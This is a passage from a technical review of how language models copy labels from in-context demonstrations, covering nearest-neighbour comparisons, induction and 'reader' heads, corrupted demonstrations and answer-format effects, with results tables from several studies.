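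The CCC result is the most telling one. With definitions, Llama's F1 was within 0.01 of the vote's, so the scores alone would suggest that it was voting. Yet when the labels changed, it kept four out of five answers that a vote would have changed if it had produced them. (The model may have had few neighbours with either label for some of these queries, which would make its rate lower than a fair comparison would.)

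A second set of tests moved definitions to different labels. When every definition moved but the demonstrations kept their original labels, Mistral scored 0.02 against the new definitions. Relabelling the demonstrations to match the definitions raised this to between 0.49 and 0.70. The low score does not show that demonstrations always outweigh definitions, because the category names also agreed with the demonstrations. In a test that swapped just one pair of definitions, replacing the names with neutral identifiers raised Mistral's score against the new definitions from 0.22 to 0.48 on CCC but made almost no difference on Manifesto.

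The improvement after relabelling isn't evidence that Mistral used the definitions either, because a model that only copied its neighbours' labels would also do well once those labels matched the new definitions. This is a reason to relabel the stored examples when revising a set of categories, since changing only the definitions may leave the model following the old scheme.

Milios and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023. They replaced each retrieved demonstration with another example of the same class, so that the label counts stayed the same but the texts were no longer the closest ones. Accuracy hardly changed on GoEmotions but fell on HWU64, so the models there were not simply giving the most frequent label in the prompt. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations lowered accuracy most on HWU64, and the drop grew with the number of demonstrations. Larger models lost more accuracy,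 as in the flipped-label experiments, but accuracy stayed well above chance, so the models could still rely partly on the category names.

### Training on the labels instead

If a model relies on neighbouring examples because it doesn't apply the definitions, training it on the task might help. Mishra and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on thousands of human-labelled texts from each dataset, using small add-on modules. They then gave the models 1,000 documents per dataset with no demonstrations, and moved the definitions to different labels in ten ways.

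Before training, Mistral followed the moved definitions on 11% of CCC documents, 13% of BFRS and 3% of Manifesto. It gave the original label on 56%, 21% and 30%, respectively. Most of its remaining answers matched neither.

Training raised agreement with the original labels in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 points. Agreement with the moved definitions fell by 3 to 4 points for both models on CCC, and rose reliably only for Llama on Manifesto, by 2 points. F1 under the ordinary definitions improved in every case. The models became better at reproducing the dataset's labels without becoming better at following written rules. This is unsurprising because a model can learn to predict the training labels from the texts without using the definitions.

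The audit contained no demonstrations, so it can't show whether fine-tuning makes a model copy its neighbours' labels less. It does show that removing demonstrations doesn't make a model apply the definitions. The model may instead use what it already associates with the category names.

### What agreement with a vote can show

In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three models with votes among the same neighbours on six text datasets. They found that the models behaved much like the vote when the demonstrations were relevant to the query. But two accurate classifiers will agree on most queries even if their errors are unrelated. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini agreed with a vote among ten neighbours, calculated from their figures, and how often the two would be expected to agree if their errors were unrelated.

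| Dataset | Vote accuracy | Model accuracy | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 88% | 89% | 79% | 91% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 72% | 92% | 68% | 72% |
| AuTexTification (human or machine author) | 59% | 58% | 51% | 56% |

On AuTexTification, the model and the nearest-neighbour vote have almost identical scores, but they agree little more often than chance. On SST-2, the model is far better than the vote, and they agree 72% of the time, which is close to what the model's accuracy alone would produce. When all ten neighbours share a label, the model still chooses a different one 13% of the time.

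Only AG News shows much extra agreement. Copying could explain it, but so could ambiguous articles. For example, an article about a technology company's profits is hard to classify. If its neighbours are labelled "business" and its words also suggest business, the model and the nearest-neighbour vote will make the same mistake independently.

Narnoli and Surdeanu found that the language model and the nearest-neighbour vote agreed more on datasets where people judged the demonstrations more relevant, with a correlation of 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini at 20 demonstrations. This comparison covers only six datasets, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show that relevance causes the agreement. Relevant neighbours also make the vote more accurate, which by itself brings its answers closer to those of an accurate model. They recommend using a vote instead of a language model when good neighbours are available,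 which requires only that the two be equally accurate, whatever causes their agreement.

A better test of copying is to choose neighbours whose labels are less reliable and see whether the model's accuracy falls. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 classify IMDB film reviews using three neighbours from SST-2. When an encoder trained on sentiment chose the neighbours, a vote among their labels scored 92.5% and GPT-3 scored 93.4%, so GPT-3 could have been copying the majority label. When a general-purpose encoder chose them, the vote dropped to 50.2%, no better than guessing, while GPT-3 still scored 92.0%. A label copied from those neighbours would be wrong about half the time, and GPT-3 was wrong on only 8% of reviews, so it can have copied on at most about 16% of them.

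The tables gave the opposite result. When Wang and colleagues switched to an encoder that found neighbours that were less useful, the nearest-neighbour vote lost 15.9 points, Gemma3-12B lost 15.7 and Qwen3-8B lost 24.2. Both models clearly depended on the neighbours, but they may have been learning from the neighbours' features as well as copying their labels.

Milios and colleagues instead improved the neighbours, by training the encoder to place texts with the same label closer together. If a model copied the nearest label on a fraction λ of queries and its other answers stayed the same, its accuracy would rise by λ times the improvement in that label's accuracy. On CLINC150, the nearest label's accuracy rose by 6.6 points and LLaMA 7B's by 2.4, which gives a λ of about 37%. On HWU64, the gains were 7.6 and 0.4 points, which gives a λ of about 6%. These estimates are rough because the new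 encoder also changed the other 19 demonstrations. On the banking task, the nearest label's accuracy rose by 2 points and LLaMA 7B's fell very slightly.

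## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have also looked inside models for the components that carry a label from a demonstration to the answer, and tried to work out what those components respond to.

### Induction heads

Induction heads were the first candidates for the mechanism behind label copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When a token appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes that token more probable as the next one. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more probable. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. When "cat" appears again, the induction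 head uses that record to find "sat".

A head that matched only exact words would be a poor classifier. The film-review prompt ends with "Sentiment:", and "negative" follows three of the four earlier occurrences of that word. The head would spread its attention over all four labels and mostly promote "negative", which is majority label bias. To answer correctly, it must also match something about the reviews. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models contain such "fuzzy" induction heads, which find a similar earlier context and copy what came next.

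Their evidence for this in large models is mostly correlational. They also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which differs from accuracy on a few labelled examples.

### Removing induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy directly. They ranked the heads of Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B by how well each head picked out the next token in repeated random sequences. They then replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads) with that head's average output over other text. As a control, they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

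The table shows some of Llama's results with arbitrary labels. In the letter task, strings such as "X H X H" have the label "Foo" and random strings have "Bar". The word tasks sort pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

| Task | Full model | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, two classes, 10 demonstrations | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
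| Word pairs, two classes, 10 demonstrations | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, four classes, 20 demonstrations | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

In the two-class word task, Crosbie and Shutova left out examples that shared a word with the query, such as "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark", so repeated words can't easily explain what the heads contributed. Blocking only the attention that fits the induction pattern, and leaving the heads otherwise intact, hurt performance about as much as disabling the heads entirely.

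On ordinary datasets, they measured how much ten demonstrations improved on a zero-shot prompt. For a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, removing 1% of heads cut that benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% when the heads were chosen at random. On SST-2 it cut the benefit by 113%, so Llama did worse with demonstrations than without them. With "Foo" and "Bar" as labels, removing the heads lowered accuracy by around 20 points on all three datasets where the model could do the task at all.

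Removing an attention head can't show which of its properties mattered. Some heads carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task that can make a model do the task without demonstrations when added to its activations. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from function vectors. In 12 models with up to seven billion parameters, induction heads also tended to score fairly high as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, models above one billion parameters lost about as little accuracy as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

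The tasks may explain part of this disagreement. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, every label appears in the demonstrations, so a model can always get the answer by copying. Yin and Steinhardt averaged results over 19 language tasks and say the correct output is not in the prompt. If that includes the demonstrations, a head that copies tokens could hardly help. Both studies also identified induction heads using exact repetition, which could miss heads that match texts by class.

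### False labels and the late layers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Danny Halawi, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt gave eleven models, three of them instruction-tuned, demonstrations from 14 datasets with the labels permuted so that they were wrong. With 40 of these demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct ones. They then used the logit lens to find the layers where the loss of accuracy arose.

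In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and permuted labels. The two accuracies then diverged abruptly, which in GPT-J happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With permuted labels, accuracy fell from there on, and on all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking.

To find the cause, they switched off either the attention heads or the MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each position separately) in the late layers. The table gives average accuracy.

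| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Late heads off | Late MLPs off | Correct labels, full model | Late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

The late heads clearly caused most of the harm in GPT-J, but switching them off in GPT-NeoX did not reduce the harm there. The general claim that late heads cause overthinking therefore has little evidence outside GPT-J.

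Halawi and colleagues then looked for the individual heads responsible. They scored each head by its attention from the end of the prompt to the demonstration labels:

score = attention to labels of the query's class − (attention to all other labels) / (number of classes − 1)

For this score, a label counts as belonging to the query's class if the text before it belongs to that class, even if the label is wrong. With three classes, a head that puts 0.5 of its attention on labels of the query's class and a total of 0.2 on labels of the other two scores 0.4 (0.5 minus half of 0.2). In a toy task where "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" were all labeled "sport", one high-scoring head attended to "sport" when the query was "beet".

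Switching off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J narrowed the gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% on average. According to the table, switching off every head after layer 16 narrowed it by 40%, so these five account for nearly all of the late heads' contribution. Halawi and colleagues chose the five using only the toy task, which makes their effect on other tasks more impressive. But when only half of the demonstrations had permuted labels, the average reduction was 15.1%, and on some datasets the gap widened.

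Halawi and colleagues call these components false induction heads, and suggest that the model computes the right answer but copies the wrong one. The scoring formula suggests that the heads may instead be learning the mapping in the prompt, since a head scores well only if it picks out demonstrations of the query's class, which such learning requires. When the labels are permuted, the heads find the right demonstrations and copy the labels the experimenter assigned. The correct answers in the middle layers seem to come from prior knowledge, because stopping early no longer beat guessing when Halawi and colleagues changed the SST-2 labels to "A" and "B".

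*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports that the same kind of head helps models with ciphers and base-8 addition, where the task is to follow an unusual rule in the prompt. This is also a reason to be careful about removing such heads.

### Three steps from text to label

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, give a fuller account of how a label travels. They studied Llama 3 and Falcon models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with four demonstrations per prompt, and divide the process into three steps:

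1. The model gathers a representation of each text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Sentiment:".
2. Attention heads copy that representation to the label's position, where it joins the representation of the label word. They do this just as readily when the label is wrong.
3. At the colon after the query, other heads find label positions whose stored text resembles the query, and copy the labels from there.

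More than half of the heads in the third step attended too weakly to the right labels to count as selective, and most copied from the labels almost at random. Cho and colleagues suggest that unselective heads cause majority label bias because they pass on each label in proportion to its frequency. They trace recency bias to the first step, where a text's representation depends partly on its position. The same demonstration therefore resembles the query more when it is closer to it. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on measurements of attention and similarity, and Cho and colleagues didn't test whether removing the unselective heads removes majority label bias.

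They tested the steps directly by blocking attention between particular positions in Llama 3 8B. The model scored 68.6% with four demonstrations and 50.7% with none. Preventing the last colon from attending to the labels lowered the score by 10.2 points, 57% of the gain from the demonstrations. Blocking the copy from each demonstration's colon to its label lowered it by only 3.4 points, although the third step should fail if label positions hold no information about their texts.

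So the model has other routes. In one possible route, later colons copy the label the model has already predicted at each demonstration's colon. A label position could also collect information from the words of its demonstration's text without going through the colon, and a more recent study found attention heads that do this.

### A class and a label in one place

Gao and Gao give the most detailed account. They did most of their work on Qwen3-4B and repeated the main tests on SmolLM3-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Most of their prompts had six or twelve demonstrations from two classes, with each demonstration written as a sentence, an arrow and an arbitrary label.

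Every position in a transformer has a key and a value for each attention head. The key determines how much attention the position gets, and the value is what the head copies from it. Gao and Gao found that at a label's position, the value encodes the label and the key encodes the class of the preceding sentence.

They showed this by activation patching. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt moved Qwen's margin by about 7.2 nats. Patching in only the attention values at the label positions from the swapped prompt, in layers 21 to 29, reproduced 86% of that shift. When they instead kept the labels and replaced one sentence with another of the opposite class, most of the effect came through the attention keys.

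Patching the keys and values at the label positions in all layers reproduced the exchange perfectly, but Gao and Gao prove that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at the labels, so once the patch replaces everything that other positions can read from there, the rest of the computation must match the other prompt's. A patch is informative about the model only when it covers only some of the layers, or the keys without the values.

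About twenty attention heads in the middle layers attend to the words of each example sentence and write its class into the position of its label. None of these heads accounts for more than 5% of the effect. The model then computes the class of the query. In Qwen, two heads account for 40% of the effect of changing the query's class, while in the other models this effect is distributed over more heads. Finally, about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match.

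The reader heads are in effect induction heads that match a class instead of a word. Tests based on exact repetition don't reliably find them. In Llama, removing the sixteen heads that scored highest on such a test raised the margin by about one nat, because those heads had been reducing the reader heads' effect.

Removing twenty reader heads from Qwen lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Removing any single reader head changed the margin by at most 0.09 nats, so someone who removed heads one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered. Liu found a related problem in fixated models, where patching a few heads restored the right answer but switching off the same heads did not.

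### How much attention the matching labels get

A head has a total attention of 1 to distribute, and each position's share is proportional to the exponential of its score, or logit. Gao and Gao set the logit of a non-matching label to zero. If N is the number of labels in the prompt, n the number whose class matches the query, L the logit of a matching label, and S the weight of everything else, then the attention on matching labels is

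m = n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + S)

Much of S comes from the first token of the prompt, where these heads put attention that doesn't go to labels. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

Suppose, for illustration, that six of twelve labels match, L is 2 and S is 20. The matching labels have a weight of 6 × 7.39 = 44.3, so they get 44.3 / (44.3 + 6 + 20) = 0.63 of the attention. Now suppose S rises by 3.25 nats, a factor of about 26, to 516. The matching labels then get 44.3 / (44.3 + 6 + 516) = 0.08. The ratio of attention on matching labels to attention on non-matching ones is unchanged, but the head copies very little from either.

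Gao and Gao fitted the formula's constants for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two to six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. With the same constants, it also predicted attention fairly well on prompts with one demonstration per class.

The formula failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. The median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula overestimated the attention for more than nine heads in ten. In the example above, it predicts that going from six matching labels out of twelve to nine out of eighteen will raise their share from 0.63 to 0.70. In real heads the share barely changed. One reader put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine, so each label's share fell by about a third. Adding demonstrations therefore dilutes the influence of each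 one, at least in these heads. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why a head's total stays fixed.

### A repeated label opens the read

Gao and Gao measured the example's 3.25-nat change in a reader head. The change depends on whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. It could still use a label that appeared only once, as long as other labels repeated.

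Heads in the early layers detect the repetition, and later heads collect the result at the end of the prompt as a single direction in the activations. Adding that direction to a prompt without repeated labels weakened the sink relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in the three readers that responded most. Gao and Gao call this signal a gate. They argue that a model needs one because demonstrations are rare in ordinary text, where copying an earlier label would usually be a mistake.

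Removing the signal from the twenty readers cancelled only a quarter to a third of its effect on Qwen's answers, so the route is only partly known. The gate is much weaker in Llama, which produced a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen.

To find out why models have a gate, Gao and Gao trained a very small transformer (four layers, 3.4 million parameters) from scratch. Each "sentence" was three invented words that shared exactly one hidden class, and the labels changed with every prompt. The model learned the task and developed the stored classes and the readers, but no gate. It answered equally well whether or not labels repeated.

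They then changed the training data so that the right answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned the task, and a gate appeared in all four. The margin was about 9 nats on prompts with repeated labels and about 2 on the others. In two runs, pushing the activations towards "no repetition" reduced the larger margin to about 1 nat, while a random push of the same size left it at 6 or 7. In a third run, only the opposite push had a clear effect, and in the fourth, neither push did. A gate therefore seems to form when copying is sometimes wrong and repeated labels indicate when it is right. It is reasonable to guess that the same pressure produced the gates in the large models, but this experiment can't confirm it.

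### Heads that oppose the latest label

The readers give more weight to recent labels. Their logits rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, so the last label gets 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counteract this by lowering the probability of the most recent label.

Removing the brakes from Qwen raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but left the model biased towards whichever label came last. The average rose because the brakes weaken right answers as well as wrong ones. A researcher looking only at this average would wrongly conclude that removing the brakes improves the model.

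Even with the braking mechanisms intact, reordering the demonstrations shifted the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts, though the shifts cancelled out on average. A model's recency bias may therefore be the difference between two large opposing effects, which could help explain why some models favour the last label, some the first, and some neither.

### Correct lookup and mistaken copying

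The same attention heads can look up the right label or copy a wrong one, depending on what they match. Apart from the sink, the attention formula is the same as the weighted vote at the start of the report. In that example, matching on sentiment gives the dialogue review the right label, while matching on wording gives it the label of the lookalike.

The formula also shows how strong the match has to be. That prompt has three "negative" labels and one "positive", so if the heads match sentiment, "positive" gets more attention than "negative" only when L exceeds log 3, or about 1.1. With L at 2, "positive" gets 71% of the attention on labels. With L at 0.4, it gets only 33%, and the result is majority label bias.

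Gao and Gao put a single reader's preference for the right class at only 0.2 to 0.4 nats, which would not be enough here. A weak preference was enough for their prompts, all of which contained equal numbers of each label. They did not test whether the readers produce majority label bias when the numbers differ.

Liu found that one demonstration could undo fixation when it came last but not when it came first, and the formula also suggests how this could happen. Suppose a prompt has seven "cat" labels and one "dog", the query is a dog, only the "dog" label matches, and L is 2. If the logits also rise steadily by a total of 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, "dog" gets 39% of the attention on labels when it is first and 62% when it is last. If all eight labels are "cat", the match makes no difference, because every position holds the same label. These figures are calculated rather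 than measured, and Liu used different models, but they show that a modest preference for recent labels can reverse an answer when the other influences nearly balance.

Models cannot use some classes to match a new input to the demonstrations. Gao and Gao tested rules such as whether a word has an even number of letters, and the models failed regardless of the number of demonstrations. The models' activations at the end of the prompt did not represent those classes in a simple form. Inserting the missing class information at the label positions by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. The mechanism for reading labels from the demonstrations therefore worked, but it lacked the class information needed for matching. Without that information, a model can still copy labels, but only their frequency and position can guide its choice.

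### Labels that mean something

When the labels are real words, prior knowledge contributes to the answer as well. Gao and Gao separated its share from that of the demonstrations by running each prompt once with ordinary labels and once with flipped ones. If M₁ and M₂ are the two margins, measured against the labels in the prompt, then

part that follows the demonstrations = (M₁ + M₂) / 2

part that follows word meaning = (M₁ − M₂) / 2

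For Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so about 2.9 nats came from the demonstrations and 2.5 from the meaning of the words. The table shows how this split changes with model size.

| Qwen3 base model | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Follows demonstrations | Follows meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
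| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Models of every size had readers, brakes and a working gate. Larger models follow flipped labels better because the part that follows the demonstrations grows faster with size than the part that follows the words' meaning, and because the brakes hold back more of that meaning. The difference between small and large models in the flipped-label experiments therefore need not come from an ability that small models lack. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, both parts were more than two and a half times as large as in the base model, but their ratio hardly changed.

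To check whether they had found enough of the mechanism, Gao and Gao also ran a test in which they kept the outputs of 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads at the end of the prompt and replaced the rest with values from comparable prompts. With arbitrary labels, the margin was higher than in the intact model, while a random set of 189 heads did much worse. The result depends heavily on the replacement values. In an earlier version with fewer heads, the chosen set did no better than a random one when the other heads' outputs were replaced with their averages over ordinary text. The test left the label positions untouched, so it supports the account of how the model reads the stored classes, but not the account of how it stores them.

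All of this evidence comes from models of at most eight billion parameters classifying short sentences, mostly into two classes. It is unknown whether the same parts of the model handle fifty categories or a prompt full of retrieved paragraphs, and the formula's failure at eighteen demonstrations is a reason not to assume they do.

### One corrupted demonstration

Gao and Gao's demonstrations never contradicted each other. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) corrupted one demonstration and left the rest correct. Both of their tasks require the model to infer a rule. In one, it sees equations such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and must work out whether the question mark stands for plus, minus or times, then apply that operation to new numbers. In the other, it must learn what invented words mean. The researchers tested four Qwen3 and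 Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and let them reason step by step before answering.

One corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the prompt also contained seven correct demonstrations. In the arithmetic task, when the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama 3.2 3B. Both rates are well above the 50% expected if a model picked at random between the two wrong operators. The models applied the corrupted rule to new numbers instead of repeating the number in the prompt, so this isn't label copying in the strict sense.

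The activations showed traces of both rules in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed neither with much probability until the late layers. Jiao and colleagues identified two groups of heads that match these stages. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend unevenly to the demonstrations, and their output changes sharply when one they attend to heavily is corrupted. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, reduce their support for the correct rule most when a corrupted demonstration is present.

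They then masked 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind and measured accuracy on corrupted arithmetic prompts. The table gives the largest relative improvement for each kind of head and the result of masking the same number of random heads.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Random heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5% (10 heads) | −4.7% | +10.3% (5 heads) | −0.9% |
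| Qwen3-4B | +1.9% (5 heads) | −0.4% | +1.9% (8 heads) | −2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.1% (8 heads) | −2.2% | +4.3% (8 heads) | −2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.6% (8 heads) | −2.6% | +2.0% (8 heads) | −2.6% |

Masking the chosen heads usually helped and masking random ones always hurt, so the selection found heads that matter. Jiao and colleagues emphasise improvements of more than 10%, but these are the best 2 of 24 results. They are also relative, so a 10% improvement would take a model from 60% accuracy to about 66%. No setting improved Qwen3-4B by as much as 2%. Most of the damage from a corrupted demonstration probably passes through heads outside these small groups, as one would expect from the large populations of readers and brakes in Gao and Gao's models.

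## Comparisons with and without demonstrations

Switching off attention heads removes only part of the effect of demonstrations. Comparing prompts with and without demonstrations shows the whole effect, which can be harmful even when every label is correct. For example, Mishra and colleagues found that random demonstrations lowered the scores of both their models on protest news.

The overall effect of adding demonstrations is hard to interpret because they change several things at once. They show which answers are allowed and how to write them, supply labels that the model can copy, lengthen the prompt, and may mislead the model with their content. Some of these changes raise accuracy and others lower it, so average accuracy can rise while many individual answers go from right to wrong.

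### Learning how to answer

In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Quanyu Long and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from showing the model what an answer looks like. They tested ChatGPT and three other instruction-tuned models on nine classification datasets. The models answered in free text, and a program searched each answer for a permitted label. Without demonstrations, the program often found none, and the answer was counted as wrong. For example, a model might classify a news story as "Politics", which was not one of the four categories. Asked whether one sentence follows from another, it might reply "Entailment Failure", which has the same meaning as the correct label, "non-entailment", but in a form that the program didn't recognise.

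Five random demonstrations made almost all answers readable. Long and colleagues split the resulting change in accuracy into three parts, where N is the number of queries:

label set = (right answers gained as answers move into the set − right answers lost as others leave it) / N

format = the same difference for answers that were in the set but in an unrecognised form

discrimination = (wrong-to-right changes − right-to-wrong changes) / N

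Discrimination includes only queries for which the model gave a readable answer both with and without demonstrations. The table gives the averages in percentage points. Llama 2's averages cover seven datasets because its safety training kept it from answering usefully on the two hate speech tasks.

| Model | Label set | Format | Discrimination | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 19.3 |
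| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 14.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 8.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 17.0 |

By these definitions the three parts should add up to the total, but they fall short by 0.4 to 4.3 points, so the split is approximate. Even if all the missing points belonged to discrimination, it would contribute at most 5.2 points for any model, and the other two parts would still contribute at least 10. Mistral's average gain also depends heavily on TREC, a dataset for sorting questions into six types, where its accuracy rose by 59 points from a zero-shot score of 6%. Its average gain on the other eight datasets was only 2.6 points.

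An instruction can also tell the model which answers are allowed. Long and colleagues added a list of the permitted labels to the zero-shot prompt and compared average accuracy. (Their averages differ slightly from one breakdown to another, so the gains here don't exactly match those above.)

| Model | No list, no demonstrations | List only | Demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.5% | 73.6% | 72.9% | 73.4% |
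| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 58.9% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 73.0% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.1% | 63.2% | 73.9% | 74.8% |

Once the prompt listed the labels, demonstrations made almost no difference to the two OpenAI models' scores and added 3 points to Mistral's. They added nearly 12 points to Llama 2's, partly because 13% of its answers were unreadable when it had only the list. Demonstrations therefore look far more useful than they are when compared with a zero-shot prompt that doesn't name the labels.

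This also helps explain why wrong labels can do little damage. When every demonstration had a wrong label, the total gain shrank by only 1 to 5 points, because the model still learned which answers were allowed. That can't explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments, because their scoring compared only the permitted labels and so ruled out unreadable answers.

### A doubled score that hides lost answers

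Llama 2's accuracy on TREC rose from 28% to 57% with five demonstrations, but this average doesn't show how much harm the demonstrations also did. The table breaks the change down per 100 questions, using the rates that Long and colleagues report.

| Questions | Right without demonstrations | Right with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 34 with a readable zero-shot answer | 28 | 20 |
| 66 with an unreadable zero-shot answer | 0 | 37 |
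| All 100 | 28 | 57 |

On the 34 questions that the model could already answer in the required form, adding demonstrations lowered accuracy from about 82% to 59%. The model lost about ten right answers in this group and corrected fewer than three wrong ones. The 37 right answers from the other group more than offset this loss.

ChatGPT had a similar problem when labeling posts from a white supremacist forum as hate or not. Among its readable answers, 20% went from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. Many more of its answers became readable, which limited the fall in its overall accuracy to less than 4 points.

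Across all the datasets, changes in the two directions were closer to equal. The table gives them as percentages of the answers that were readable both times, first with random demonstrations and then with retrieved ones.

| Model | Right to wrong, random | Wrong to right, random | Right to wrong, retrieved | Wrong to right, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10.4% | 13.1% | 10.1% | 15.7% |
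| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 8.0% | 10.3% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13.4% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 12.5% |

Retrieval helped three of the models mainly by correcting more wrong answers. It did little to prevent the demonstrations from spoiling right ones.

Some of the spoiled answers probably changed by chance, because the models generated text partly at random (at a temperature of 1). But random variation would turn about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so it can't explain a large imbalance like Llama 2's on TREC or ChatGPT's on the forum posts. A second zero-shot run would have shown how many of the other changes were random.

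### Demonstrations from the right and wrong classes

To test whether the models were following the demonstrations' labels, Long and colleagues used each query's correct label to choose its five demonstrations. All five came from the query's class in one condition and from other classes in another. They chose the demonstrations either at random or for their similarity to the query. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from the zero-shot prompt.

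| Model | Same class, random | Same class, similar | Other classes, random | Other classes, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +13.7 | +17.4 | −8.4 | −17.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | +6.1 | +10.3 | +10.8 | +4.5 |
| Mistral 7B | +9.9 | +19.4 | −7.1 | −12.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | +18.4 | +27.1 | −9.2 | −15.3 |

None of the four models simply copied labels, since a model that always did so would score 100% with demonstrations from the query's class and 0% with demonstrations from other classes. The models averaged between 69% and 84% with similar demonstrations from the query's class, and between 37% and 63% with similar demonstrations from other classes. The two OpenAI models did worse with five demonstrations from the query's class than with a random mixture. GPT-3.5 Instruct did better with five demonstrations from other classes than with none, probably because they still showed it how to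 answer.

The losses with other-class demonstrations can't all come from copying either. For ChatGPT, random demonstrations from other classes lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, but its discrimination score was slightly positive. It lost accuracy because the share of its answers that the program could read fell by 15 points overall, and by 65 points on a set of tweets labelled as hate or not. If all five demonstrations are labelled "hate" and the tweet is harmless, the model has to word the other answer itself, and the program may not recognise it. The effect of demonstrations on answer format can therefore lower accuracy as well as raise it.

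The best evidence of copying comes from comparing the two kinds of other-class demonstrations. Both have labels that are wrong for the query, but the similar ones lowered the discrimination score by 5 to 6 points more than the random ones in all four models. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that models copy more from texts that resemble the query. Much of the difference came from AG News, where similarity may not be the only cause. The articles most like the query probably share one wrong label more often than random articles from the three wrong topics do, which would add majority label bias.

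### Correct demonstrations that mislead

A demonstration can have a correct label and still resemble a query with the opposite label. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested such examples in sentiment classification of film reviews. They edited demonstrations to reverse their meaning while keeping most of the words, and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, but changing "can" to "can't" makes it negative.

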